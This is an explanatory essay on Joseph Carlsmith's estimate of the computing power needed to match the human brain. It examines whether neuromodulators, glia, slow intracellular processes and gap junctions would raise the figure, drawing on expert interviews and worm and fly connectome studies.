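# Neuromodulators, gap junctions and slow cell processes in Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

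## How Carlsmith's estimate works, and the two views of what it leaves out

Forecasters of artificial intelligence have long wanted a figure for the computing power of the human brain, because it gives a rough idea of how powerful a computer would have to be to do what people do. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both based well-known forecasts on such a figure. In September 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving), published a long study of the evidence, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith (2020) found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 floating point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match the brain. A floating point operation is one arithmetic step on two numbers. For scale, the V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to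 10^14 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith reached this central range by adding up the computation needed for electrical impulses at the junctions between brain cells, for determining when the cells fire, and for learning. Brain cells also signal in other ways. They release chemicals that spread to whole groups of neighbours, they pass current directly into one another, and their internal chemistry shifts over minutes and days. Carlsmith added nothing to the total for these processes. He accepted that some of them matter a good deal to thought, but he judged that they take little computation, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. His colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on his analysis to forecast when developers could train very capable AI systems, so a mistake in his estimate could also affect her forecast.

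### What "enough" means

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s are enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that the brain can perform. He defined a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include taking at most an hour to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it, and taking at most a week to referee a paper submitted to *Nature*. He left out consciousness, as well as memory and the speed of moving data around, which he assumed were adequate.

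Carlsmith explains his aim by comparing it to building a brick bridge over a river when you know of only one bridge that already crosses it. If the old bridge is brick, you can count its bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough, but you still won't know the smallest number that would work. If it is steel, no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it. Carlsmith's figures are likewise amounts of computing power that ought to be enough, and a more efficient program might need far less.

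Carlsmith's question covers "any task" the brain can do, including learning a new skill over weeks. A process that takes days to act therefore falls within the question, even though it could not affect a task that lasts a minute.

### The cells and their signals

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving signals. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. If the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical impulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon to the cell's contacts with other neurons.

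Most of those contacts are chemical synapses. An arriving spike can release a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. Modellers summarise the expected size of this change in one number, the synaptic weight. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse". What he calls standard neuron signalling consists of synaptic transmission and the process that determines whether each neuron fires.

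Neurons release chemicals called neuromodulators, which change how groups of cells respond, often over seconds or longer. Many neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that diffuse between cells, act this way.

A gap junction, or electrical synapse, is a channel that joins two cells directly. Current flows through it in a fraction of a millisecond with no chemical messenger, and it can flow in both directions.

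Slow intracellular processes are changes inside a cell that take seconds to days. A molecule that binds to the cell's surface can set off a chain of reactions inside, and neural activity can switch on genes, which changes what the cell makes.

Carlsmith's general reason for ignoring most of what happens inside cells is that an internal process can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out the chemistry behind them. For example, it has to include the effect of gene expression on how the cell fires and connects, but not the individual molecules involved. This argument limits what a model has to reproduce, but it doesn't establish how much arithmetic that takes.

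### The sum

Carlsmith's main approach, the mechanistic method, is to estimate the FLOP/s that would model the brain's biological mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its task performance. He starts with synapses:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

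Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than many earlier writers did, based largely on how much energy firing takes. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for its neurons to average about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If the true average is instead nearer 10, the top of Carlsmith's range rises to 10^18.

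The low figure is one FLOP per spike because a spike either happens or does not. Its immediate effect is to add the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one addition. The high figure of 100 covers Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's conductance rises and falls after each spike, and leaves room for other complications.

Carlsmith estimates the computation for firing decisions separately. The low estimate treats each of 10^11 neurons as a simple threshold unit, of the kind common in machine learning, that a computer updates every 10 milliseconds. The high estimate uses the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. It takes about 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or roughly a million per second for each neuron. A model by Eugene Izhikevich falls between the two. It reproduces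 many known firing patterns using 13 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith considers Izhikevich's model a decent default and Hodgkin-Huxley overkill.

| Component | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic transmission | 1 FLOP per spike through synapse: 10^13 FLOP/s | 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse: 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Firing decisions | Threshold unit, 100 FLOP/s per neuron: 10^13 FLOP/s | Hodgkin-Huxley, 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron: 10^17 FLOP/s |
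| Learning | Under 1 FLOP per spike through synapse: below 10^13 FLOP/s | 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse: 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Other signalling mechanisms | No meaningful addition | No meaningful addition |

Strictly, the first three rows add up to about 3×10^13 to 3×10^17, but Carlsmith thinks that sum implies more precision than its inputs have. The agreement between the rows is also less impressive than it looks because, as he explains in an endnote, he did not work them out independently. He started with one FLOP per spike through synapse, then observed that allowing 10 to 100 times as much would cover many complications.

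His final credences also draw on other methods, including an argument based on the energy available to the brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. These credences leave room for a substantial chance that the requirement lies between the two figures, so someone could show that the central range is too low by a factor of 100 without contradicting either.

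### Events and clock ticks

The synapse budget charges for computation only when a spike arrives. This is event-based budgeting. On Carlsmith's figures a given synapse receives a spike once every one to ten seconds and costs nothing in between. Many brain simulations instead charge for every element at every tick of a simulated clock. With a tick of one millisecond, that gives:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 ticks per second × 1 FLOP = 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s

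So budgeting for every time-step gives estimates that begin at the top of the central range, without assuming any undiscovered mechanism. Carlsmith acknowledges that his choice to budget per spike instead is "doing a lot of work". He argues that multiplying by zero a thousand times between spikes is an inefficiency of present computers, which some chip designers are trying to remove, and that nothing about the brain's performance seems to require it. There is also a precedent in a large cortical simulation from 2009, in which Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons at every time-step but synapses only when a spike occurred.

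Carlsmith counts the computation for neurons' firing decisions at every time step. Each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, but these frequent updates make up for the smaller number of neurons, so firing decisions need about as much computation as synapses in his table. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, suggested that a model could instead collect inputs over several time steps and then compute the whole pattern of output spikes at once, which would take less computation.

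Choosing an update rate is harder for the signals that Carlsmith left out. A modeller can count spikes, but the concentration of a chemical around a cell and the current through a gap junction have values at every moment, so the modeller has to decide how often to recompute them. The FLOP/s needed is the number of elements times updates per second times FLOPs per update. With one extra variable at each of 10^15 synapses and 10 FLOPs per update, recomputing once a second requires 10^16 FLOP/s, which is inside the central range. Recomputing the same variable every millisecond requires 10^19 FLOP/s, a hundred times the top of the range.

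### Dendrites and learning

Carlsmith names two larger worries about his own range. The first is dendrites, which he thinks are probably the biggest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions take. Dendrites combine inputs in non-linear ways and can fire spikes of their own, but simple neuron models treat them as wires that carry input to the cell body.

Dario Amodei, another technical adviser on the project, gave a reason to think this adds little. Dendrites branch like a tree, so they can't have more places for a non-linear step than they have inputs. In Carlsmith's illustration, a neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear step needs 1,010 FLOPs. With ten dendritic sub-units, each applying its own non-linear step, it needs 1,120. Even with as many sub-units as inputs, the total grows only about elevenfold. But the comparison assumes that the model already uses a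 FLOP for every input at every tick. If it computes only when spikes arrive, 1,000 synapses at one spike per second need about one FLOP per millisecond in total, and Carlsmith concedes that updating 100 or 1,000 sub-units every tick could multiply that by 100 or 1,000.

The most striking evidence for a higher estimate came from Beniaguev and colleagues in 2020. They trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer simulation of a single cortical neuron. A good fit required seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the currents that depend on NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Carlsmith estimated that the larger network would need about 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2×10^21 FLOP/s, more than ten thousand times the top of his range. He gave this result limited weight,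 partly because the work was new and partly because Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough.

The network also had to predict the cell's voltage and individual spikes very precisely, perhaps more precisely than the brain's performance requires. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing their idea directly by teaching a living cortical neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as classify handwritten digits. Carlsmith thinks success would be very strong evidence against the simple models, though Christiano is very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

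Learning could also add to the computation required. Carlsmith's ceiling of 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse covers the simple rules that many modellers use, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on both sides of it, at perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. It also covers the method that trains most artificial networks, which roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. He also argues that some learning processes are slow, since new synapses and proteins take time to build. But he adds that a model may have to update the variables behind a change much faster than the change itself appears. For example, a synapse may strengthen over an hour because of spike timings that differ by a few milliseconds. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he consulted, thought that the brain might also be tuning its ion channels, the membrane pores that set a neuron's electrical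 behaviour, which far outnumber synapses. Some slow intracellular processes and some effects of neuromodulators act by changing synapses, so they already fall under learning, and including them again under "other signalling" would count them twice.

### Important but cheap

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, Carlsmith (2020) asks how much computing power the remaining mechanisms would add to the total for synapses, firing decisions and learning, leaving aside whether they are important to thought. He applies four tests to each mechanism.

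- **Speed.** Slower parts get through less useful work per second, other things being equal.
- **Spatial precision.** A signal that goes to a whole population of cells carries fewer separate messages than one that goes to a single cell.
- **Frequency.** A mechanism that is rarer than spikes through synapses, or that acts less often, should cost less.
- **Task relevance.** An effect that researchers can produce in a dish may play no part in a living brain's performance.

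The first three tests concern the number of elements and how often they need updating, but they don't limit the FLOPs per update. A rare, slow, diffuse signal could in principle have effects that take an enormous calculation to work out. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and calls the tests heuristics rather than conceptual necessities. Still, if a mechanism fails all three, the complexity of each update has to make up the whole difference, and anyone who claims the mechanism matters this much would have to identify that complexity.

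The neuroscientist Anthony Zador reasons similarly. He told Carlsmith that global signals and slow processes may be very important to how a model functions and still add little computational burden. He expects integrate-and-fire models, which are among the simplest spiking models, or something like them to capture what a neuron contributes. He also doubts that major components of the brain remain undiscovered, given how much effort has gone into looking. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, was comfortable with using spikes through synapses to estimate the computation needed for everything except learning, and he expected gap junctions to be easy to model.

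Carlsmith is frank about the limits of these opinions as evidence. His guess that other signalling adds nothing meaningful rests mainly on his sense that computational neuroscientists treat it as secondary, and he allows that they may do so because of outdated assumptions or the limits of their instruments. Several experts told him that many in the field would give these mechanisms little emphasis, but those remarks are not in the published notes, so readers cannot check them. He consulted more than 30 people but made no rigorous attempt at a representative sample. Who took part depended partly on willingness to talk and recommendations from other interviewees, and he thinks this selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. The notes are summaries, not transcripts. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* combines points from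 conversation with points from electronic messages.

Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, saw merit in both views. He pictured "fast, real-time computation" as separate from everything else in the brain, but he also found it hard to rule out that the slow processes are numerous enough to matter in total.

### Complexity as the default

Those who hold the rival view start from the brain's biological complexity and ask whether anyone has shown that a particular simplification keeps everything that matters. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the nematode *C. elegans*, thinks it is still unknown how much simplification is possible, and that one should therefore focus on the most conservative estimates. His view comes partly from his experience with the worm. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet by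 his account no model captures even half of its behaviour. He also suspects a selection effect in the success of simple models, since the systems that resist them do not appear on lists of successes. Such models do fairly well in the retina, but in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, he thinks it safer to assume that the rest of the brain is more complex.

Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that many common simplifications lack a solid scientific foundation and are just "the way we do things". Researchers can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns a given pattern of synaptic input into output, so they can't properly test a simple model of that step. De Schutter added that evolution works by adding complexity, and that there are good reasons for the resulting complexity.

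Eric Jonas pointed to neuroscience's history of over-optimism and was unconvinced by any argument he had heard for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. He and Kording had tried standard neuroscientific methods on a simulated 6502 microprocessor, where they could observe and manipulate everything. The methods revealed interesting structure but did not describe how the chip processes information.

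These are good reasons to distrust any estimate, but on their own they do not favour a high one. For example, a shortage of FLOP/s does not seem to be what holds back the simulation of the 302 neurons in Larson's worm. People who do not understand how a machine works can also overestimate its computing power. Carlsmith imagines someone who does not understand a V100 chip and counts one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. That person would estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s for a chip that performs 10^14.

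Eve Marder's argument comes closer to showing that slow processes would raise the estimate. Marder, who studies the small circuit that drives a crustacean's stomach, says that neuroscientists separate short-term, medium-term and long-term change partly because of what they can measure and compute. In the animal, fast and slow processes interact. Carlsmith accepts that if a model had to update its slow variables as often as its fastest ones, it could need much more computing power, as with the synaptic variable above, where the figure rose from 10^16 to 10^19. But processes can interact without requiring such frequent updates. A quantity that drifts over minutes barely changes within a millisecond, so a model can hold it fixed and update it occasionally. A slow variable would take much more computation if its course depended on the fine timing of fast events. Marder and her collaborators have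 reproduced the stomach circuit's rhythms with single-compartment models of roughly the Hodgkin-Huxley kind, so her work doesn't clearly support high estimates. She notes, however, that most models fail to capture the circuit's smooth transitions from one mode of operation to another.

Some of the disagreement is about what the estimate is for. Larson's advice is sound for someone who wants a budget that will almost certainly suffice. Carlsmith wants to bet now on where the science will end up, and "we can't rule it out" is a weak reason to bet on a large number. But there is also a factual dispute, which Larson explained well when he discussed neuromodulation. A neuromodulator can shift the whole relation between a circuit's inputs and its outputs. That might be like running a different program on the same computer, or it might change how much the circuit can compute. A budget that covers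 the circuit in one state will probably cover the others if only the program changes, but it may fall short if the circuit's capacity changes too.

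## Neuromodulators, glia and slow processes inside cells

A model of the brain has to represent neuromodulation whether neuromodulation changes a circuit's program or its capacity. The computing power this takes depends mostly on how many slowly changing quantities the model tracks and how often it must recompute each one. Carlsmith and his critics agree on much of the biology but disagree mainly about those two numbers.

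### How a neuromodulator acts

Neurons store classical neurotransmitters in small vesicles at their synapses, and the released molecules cross a gap of only about 20 nanometres. Neurons store neuropeptides in larger dense-core vesicles, which can also release them outside the synapse. In a 2019 study that Carlsmith quotes, Stephen Smith and colleagues write that neuropeptides can persist for minutes and diffuse to receptors hundreds of micrometres away.

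At an ordinary synapse, the neurotransmitter binds to an ionotropic receptor, which is itself a channel and opens almost immediately. Nearly all neuropeptides bind instead to metabotropic receptors, which work through chemical reactions inside the cell. Eve Marder gives an example in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020). A neuromodulator binds to its receptor, which activates a molecule called a G-protein. About 200 milliseconds later, the resulting reactions have attached phosphate groups to some of the cell's ion channels, so the neuron responds differently to the same input.

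Neuromodulators also affect learning. Adam Marblestone describes one simple rule in which a synapse strengthens if the cells on both sides of it were active and dopamine was present within the last three seconds or so.

### Why Carlsmith expects a small cost

Carlsmith argues that these signals do badly on his tests of speed, precision and frequency. Effects through metabotropic receptors begin slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. He takes his release rates from Leng and Ludwig (2008), who estimated that a nerve terminal may fire about 400 spikes for each peptide vesicle it releases. They also estimated that a cell releases about one vesicle of oxytocin every few seconds. They call peptides "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another.

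If all 10^11 neurons released peptide at the oxytocin cells' rate, they would release roughly 3×10^10 vesicles per second, compared with at least 10^13 spikes through synapses. Using 300 FLOPs to model each vesicle would only match Carlsmith's lowest estimate for synapses. Reaching 10^17 FLOP/s would take about three million FLOPs per vesicle.

I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, though, because oxytocin cells release hormone from the pituitary into the blood and may be a poor guide to the cortex. The rate also covers only the sending cells. One vesicle's contents can reach many cells and set off a separate chain of reactions in each, so it is safer to count the variables inside the receiving cells.

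Astrocytes, star-shaped cells that wrap around synapses, are the best candidates for computation among glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that astrocytes in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions are failing, and then drive a change in its behaviour. Some astrocytes respond about 120 milliseconds after neural activity, and some detect single synaptic events, so not all astrocytes are slow or imprecise.

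Carlsmith therefore relies more on how many glia there are and how much energy they use. Better counts give about one glial cell per neuron across the whole brain, rather than the ten that neuroscientists long believed. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses 3% as much energy as a neuron. If the average glial cell took as much computing power to model as the average neuron, the total would roughly double at most. Konrad Kording also suggested a factor of two, and remarked that estimates of this kind are probably wrong by far more than that. Marblestone is convinced that glia compute, but sees no evidence that they would change the estimate by orders of magnitude.

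The weak point in this argument is its reliance on cell counts. By one estimate, a human astrocyte contacts about two million synapses. If astrocytes tracked each synapse separately, the computing power required would scale with the number of synapses, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of neurons.

### Many slow processes, interacting with fast ones

Marblestone was thinking of Smith's work when he worried that slow processes might be numerous enough to matter in total. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he adds that peptide signalling could also involve many possible states and complex interactions. Smith and colleagues found gene-expression evidence for dozens of distinct peptide networks that directly link all the neurons of the cortex. This evidence indicates which cells could send and receive each peptide, but it doesn't establish how often they do so or how complicated the effects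 are.

Carlsmith asked Marder whether neuromodulation takes little computing power to model because it is slow, and she answered that it depends on how accurate the model has to be. A modeller can apply a modulator, put the circuit into its new state and then compute only the fast activity. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, she thought that this works only while the network is stationary, and that it never really is on slow timescales. She also doubted that a single brain-wide number could represent a modulator, since a modulator spreads further when more of it is released.

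Much of her evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a crustacean stomach circuit of about 30 neurons that produces two muscle-controlling rhythms. Researchers had a wiring diagram for one of them, the pyloric rhythm, by 1980. The single-compartment models that reproduce these rhythms don't need precise settings. Prinz and colleagues (2004), whom Carlsmith cites, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model and found that very different synapse strengths and membrane properties produced similar output.

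Living crabs vary in much the same way. Gene expression in equivalent neurons differs a lot from crab to crab, but the levels are correlated within each animal. Marblestone takes this as a sign that the molecular machinery mainly keeps the circuit working. Different neuromodulators put the circuit into different states, and he finds its fast computation fairly understandable within any one state. According to the notes, "Perhaps the whole brain is like that."

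Marder thinks the smooth transitions that most models miss are central to understanding brains. For example, an animal can speed up from a walk to a run without falling over. If a neuron has eight types of ion channel and a modeller includes only three, the model will have bifurcations, points where a small change in a setting abruptly changes the model's behaviour. One hypothesis is that neurons have many types of channel with overlapping functions because the overlap smooths these transitions.

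This is good evidence that common simplifications lose something important, but weaker evidence for a large increase in FLOP/s. Going from three channel types to eight should raise the FLOP/s needed to simulate a neuron by a small factor, perhaps three. Applied to a whole brain of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, that factor would raise Carlsmith's high figure for firing decisions from 10^17 to about 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

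### What the slow variables would cost

The sums below are illustrations, with 10 FLOPs assumed for every update. Nobody has measured how many slow variables a neuron or synapse needs.

| Slow variables in the model | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in each of 10^11 neurons | 10 | 10^15 |
| 100 in each of 10^11 neurons | 1,000 | 10^17 |
| 10 at each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | 1 | 10^16 to 10^17 |
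| 10 at each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | 1,000 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The compute needed for variables that belong to a whole neuron stays within the central range even at a thousand updates per second. One variable for each of Smith's dozens of peptide networks would fit easily. So would gene expression, since even what neuroscientists call rapid expression takes minutes. Tracking 10,000 genes in every neuron once a minute would need about 2×10^14 FLOP/s. The total exceeds the range only if the model tracks variables at individual synapses and updates them very often.

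Some slow variables just add up their inputs and gradually forget them, and a model can update these rarely without losing anything. Let x be the level of such a variable, w the amount each spike adds, and τ the time in which the level decays to 37% of its starting value. If a time Δ has passed since the last update, the level after a new spike is:

x(t + Δ) = x(t) × e^(−Δ/τ) + w

The formula is exact for any Δ, so the model needs one short calculation per spike and none between spikes. It can also process spikes in batches. If τ is 10 seconds and the model updates every 0.1 seconds, treating all the spikes in a batch as simultaneous changes each spike's contribution by at most 1%.

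This method can handle fine timing, even at synapses that respond to millisecond differences between spikes. A model can give each cell a decaying trace of its recent spikes and read the traces only when another spike arrives.

A problem arises when a slow variable responds non-linearly to a fast-changing signal. For example, an enzyme at a synapse might become active only when the calcium level exceeds 5 units. A level of 10 for a tenth of a second, followed by zero for the rest of the second, would activate the enzyme, while a steady level of 1 would not, although both average 1 unit. A model that used only the average for each second couldn't tell them apart, even if the enzyme's own effects took an hour to appear.

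How much this matters depends on where the fast signal is. If it is the voltage of the whole cell, the model probably already computes it every millisecond, and adding a 10-FLOP function per neuron takes only another 10^15 FLOP/s. If every synapse has its own calcium level and threshold, the same function takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. The model could avoid some of this computation by simulating the chemistry in detail only after a spike. With ten variables at 10 FLOPs each, a hundred one-millisecond steps after every spike would take 10^4 FLOPs per spike through synapse, or 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP/s.

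Marblestone doubts that synapses are this complicated. He can imagine a synapse with dozens of internal states, whose response to each spike depends on its recent history and on which neuromodulators are present. But he would find thousands of FLOPs per spike "very strange", partly because a synapse has room for a limited number of mechanisms, each of which is noisy. His best guess is 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, which is within what Carlsmith allows for.

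A working example also suggests that modelling many slow variables may take only modestly more computation. Benna and Fusi (2016) proposed modelling a synapse as several variables that interact on different timescales, which helps it keep old memories while it learns new ones. Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) added 30 such variables per synapse to an artificial learning system, which multiplied its running time by only 1.5 to 2. Carlsmith was unsure of the details and allowed for an increase of up to 30 times. The system gets some of the benefit that synaptic chemistry might provide, though it doesn't simulate that chemistry.

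### Simulating the chemistry itself

Another approach is to count chemical events. Carlsmith's notes cite Bhalla (2014) for a figure of 10^6 chemical "computations" per neuron per second, or 100 to 1,000 per synapse if each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 10^17 per second, the top of the central range. But a chemical computation isn't a FLOP, and Carlsmith gives no conversion. If each one took 10 FLOPs, the total would be 10^18 FLOP/s.

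Estimates based on simulating the brain's molecules are much higher. In their 2008 roadmap for emulating a brain on a computer, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that modelling the brain's metabolome, the small molecules that take part in its metabolism, would take about 10^25 FLOP/s. That is 100 million times the top of Carlsmith's range. Comparing this figure with the brain's energy supply is one way to judge whether thought could require so much computation.

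Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 K, this is about 3×10^-21 joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gave a limit of 1.6×10^22, more than twice as high, because he used 1.3×10^-21 joules as the minimum energy per bit at that temperature.

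The metabolome figure is about 1,500 times the corrected limit. If the brain erases at least one bit for every operation that a model has to replace with a FLOP, most of the arithmetic in a metabolome simulation goes into describing molecules and isn't needed to match what the brain does.

That "if" is a substantial assumption, because Landauer's principle limits only erasures, and a computation whose steps can all be reversed need not erase anything. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number requires no erasure in principle, but it can take an enormous number of FLOPs. On the other hand, the limit is higher than it needs to be, because it assigns all 20 watts to computation when perhaps 25% to 40% goes to upkeep.

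The physicists Carlsmith consulted mostly doubted that the brain avoids erasure on a large scale. The brain is warm and noisy, it relies on diffusion, and a single cortical spike releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, which supplies cells with energy, for useful computation equivalent to one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2×10^20 of these molecules per second, which would put the ceiling near 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The largest total in the table above, 10^20 FLOP/s, is below Landauer's limit but above Christiano's ceiling.

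### Evidence from worms and flies

Researchers can now test how much a model of a whole small nervous system misses if it includes only synapses. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on 113 worms. The researchers used light to activate neurons in the worms' heads one at a time while recording the other neurons' calcium activity. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head, and found reliable signals in 1,310 of them.

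A simulation based on the worm's wiring diagram predicted these responses poorly. It did somewhat better on mutant worms that cannot release dense-core vesicles normally, which suggests that signals outside the synapses explain part of the mismatch. Randi and colleagues then searched for pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants. They found 53 candidates for purely extrasynaptic signalling, and think the true number is higher. These signals were about as fast as the others, and some took less than a second.

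So peptide signals are not always slow, and this weakens Carlsmith's speed argument. How far it applies to people is unclear, because Randi and colleagues note that diffusion may suit the worm's tiny body especially well. Their atlas contains no estimate of FLOPs, but it describes both wired and unwired pairs of neurons with the same kind of kernel, a function that converts the sending neuron's activity into the receiving neuron's response. This suggests that peptides in this case add connections to the model without requiring a kind of connection that takes more computation.

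Neurons may have a great many peptide connections. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) combined data on which neurons make each peptide, which neurons have a matching receptor, and where the cells lie, using 92 pairings of peptide and receptor genes. Even when signals were allowed only between neurons with fibres in the same bundle, 34% of all possible connections were present, compared with 2.5% for chemical synapses. A looser limit gave 44%. One pair of cell types was linked by 18 separate peptide channels. These are possible routes, inferred from gene expression and from binding tests outside the animal, and many may carry little or no signal.

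The peptide network is almost 14 times as dense as the synaptic one, but a model doesn't have to compute every connection separately. Cells share a diffusing chemical, so the model can work out its concentration near each cell once, however many cells released it. Under the stricter limit, the worm's 302 neurons have about 31,000 peptide connections. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues identified peptides for 51 receptors, so one activation level per receptor per neuron makes at most about 15,000 variables. The reduction would be far larger in a human brain, because the number of variables grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of pairs. This brings the computation required back to the range in the upper rows of the table.

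*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, describes a simulation of a core set of worm neurons that control movement. Its developers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with the map from Randi and colleagues. A July 2026 review, *Caenorhabditis elegans in neuroscience*, reports that neurons release classical transmitters together with several neuropeptides, and that such pairings occur in both vertebrates and invertebrates. Neither result gives a FLOP count for the extra signals.

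The best evidence for leaving these processes out comes from a model of the fruit fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They built the model of 127,400 neurons from the fly's wiring diagram and the predicted neurotransmitter of each cell. They used simple integrate-and-fire neurons with one free parameter, and left out neuromodulation and electrical synapses. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, or proboscis, fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 runs.

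They also compared the model with living flies for 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would extend the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of them also extended it. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87%, since only 14 types extended the proboscis. The test also concerns a quick reflex, where slow processes have little time to matter.

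One of the model's failures probably involves a peptide. Earlier experiments had shown that a cell type called Usnea plays a strong part in extending the proboscis, but in the model it was neither necessary nor sufficient for extension. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides. Flies need a certain gene to process neuropeptides, and when the researchers suppressed it in Usnea cells alone, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced. To correct the model, they would have to find out which cells the peptide reaches and what it does there. Adding these connections to the model would then take very little extra arithmetic.

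## Gap junctions and electric fields

Carlsmith expects neuromodulators to take little computing power to model, partly because they act slowly and imprecisely. Neither reason applies to gap junctions, which pass current between two particular cells in a fraction of a millisecond. The argument that gap junctions take little computing power therefore depends on how many there are and how simple they are to compute.

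### How current flows between coupled cells

Proteins called connexins form the pores of a gap junction. The current through them from cell i to cell j follows Ohm's law:

I = g × (V_i − V_j)

V_i and V_j are the two cells' membrane voltages, and g is the conductance, a measure of how easily current passes. Szoboszlay, Lőrincz and colleagues (2016), in *Functional Properties of Dendritic Gap Junctions in Cerebellar Golgi Cells*, estimated a mean conductance of 0.9 nanosiemens for junctions between Golgi cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. If one of these cells is 10 millivolts (mV) above its partner, a current of 9 picoamperes flows into the partner. If the partner's voltage becomes higher, the current reverses direction.

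*Physiological features of parvalbumin-expressing GABAergic interneurons* explains that any change in voltage, upward or downward, can pass through a gap junction, even if it is too small to make a cell fire. The current stops only when the two cells' voltages are equal, so a model can't skip the periods between spikes.

A single coupling usually has a small effect. When researchers injected current into one cell of a coupled pair in the locus coeruleus, a nucleus in the brainstem, the other cell's voltage changed on average by 4% as much as the first cell's, according to *Cellular composition and circuit organization of the locus coeruleus of adult mice*. At that ratio, a 10 mV change in one cell would change the other's voltage by 0.4 mV. The effect was about equally strong in both directions.

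### Why Carlsmith expects a small cost

Carlsmith suggests reasons why neuroscientists pay less attention to gap junctions than to chemical synapses. Gap junctions are much rarer, they can't amplify a signal as chemical synapses can, and neuroscientists often think of them as synchronising groups of cells, which need not involve complex processing. They also look easy to model. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* (2019), Pearlmutter says the "bottom line" is that there are few of them, and adds that they are roughly linear and involve no time delays. Adam Marblestone told Carlsmith that the coupling is sometimes so fast that modellers treat the joined cells as one neuron.

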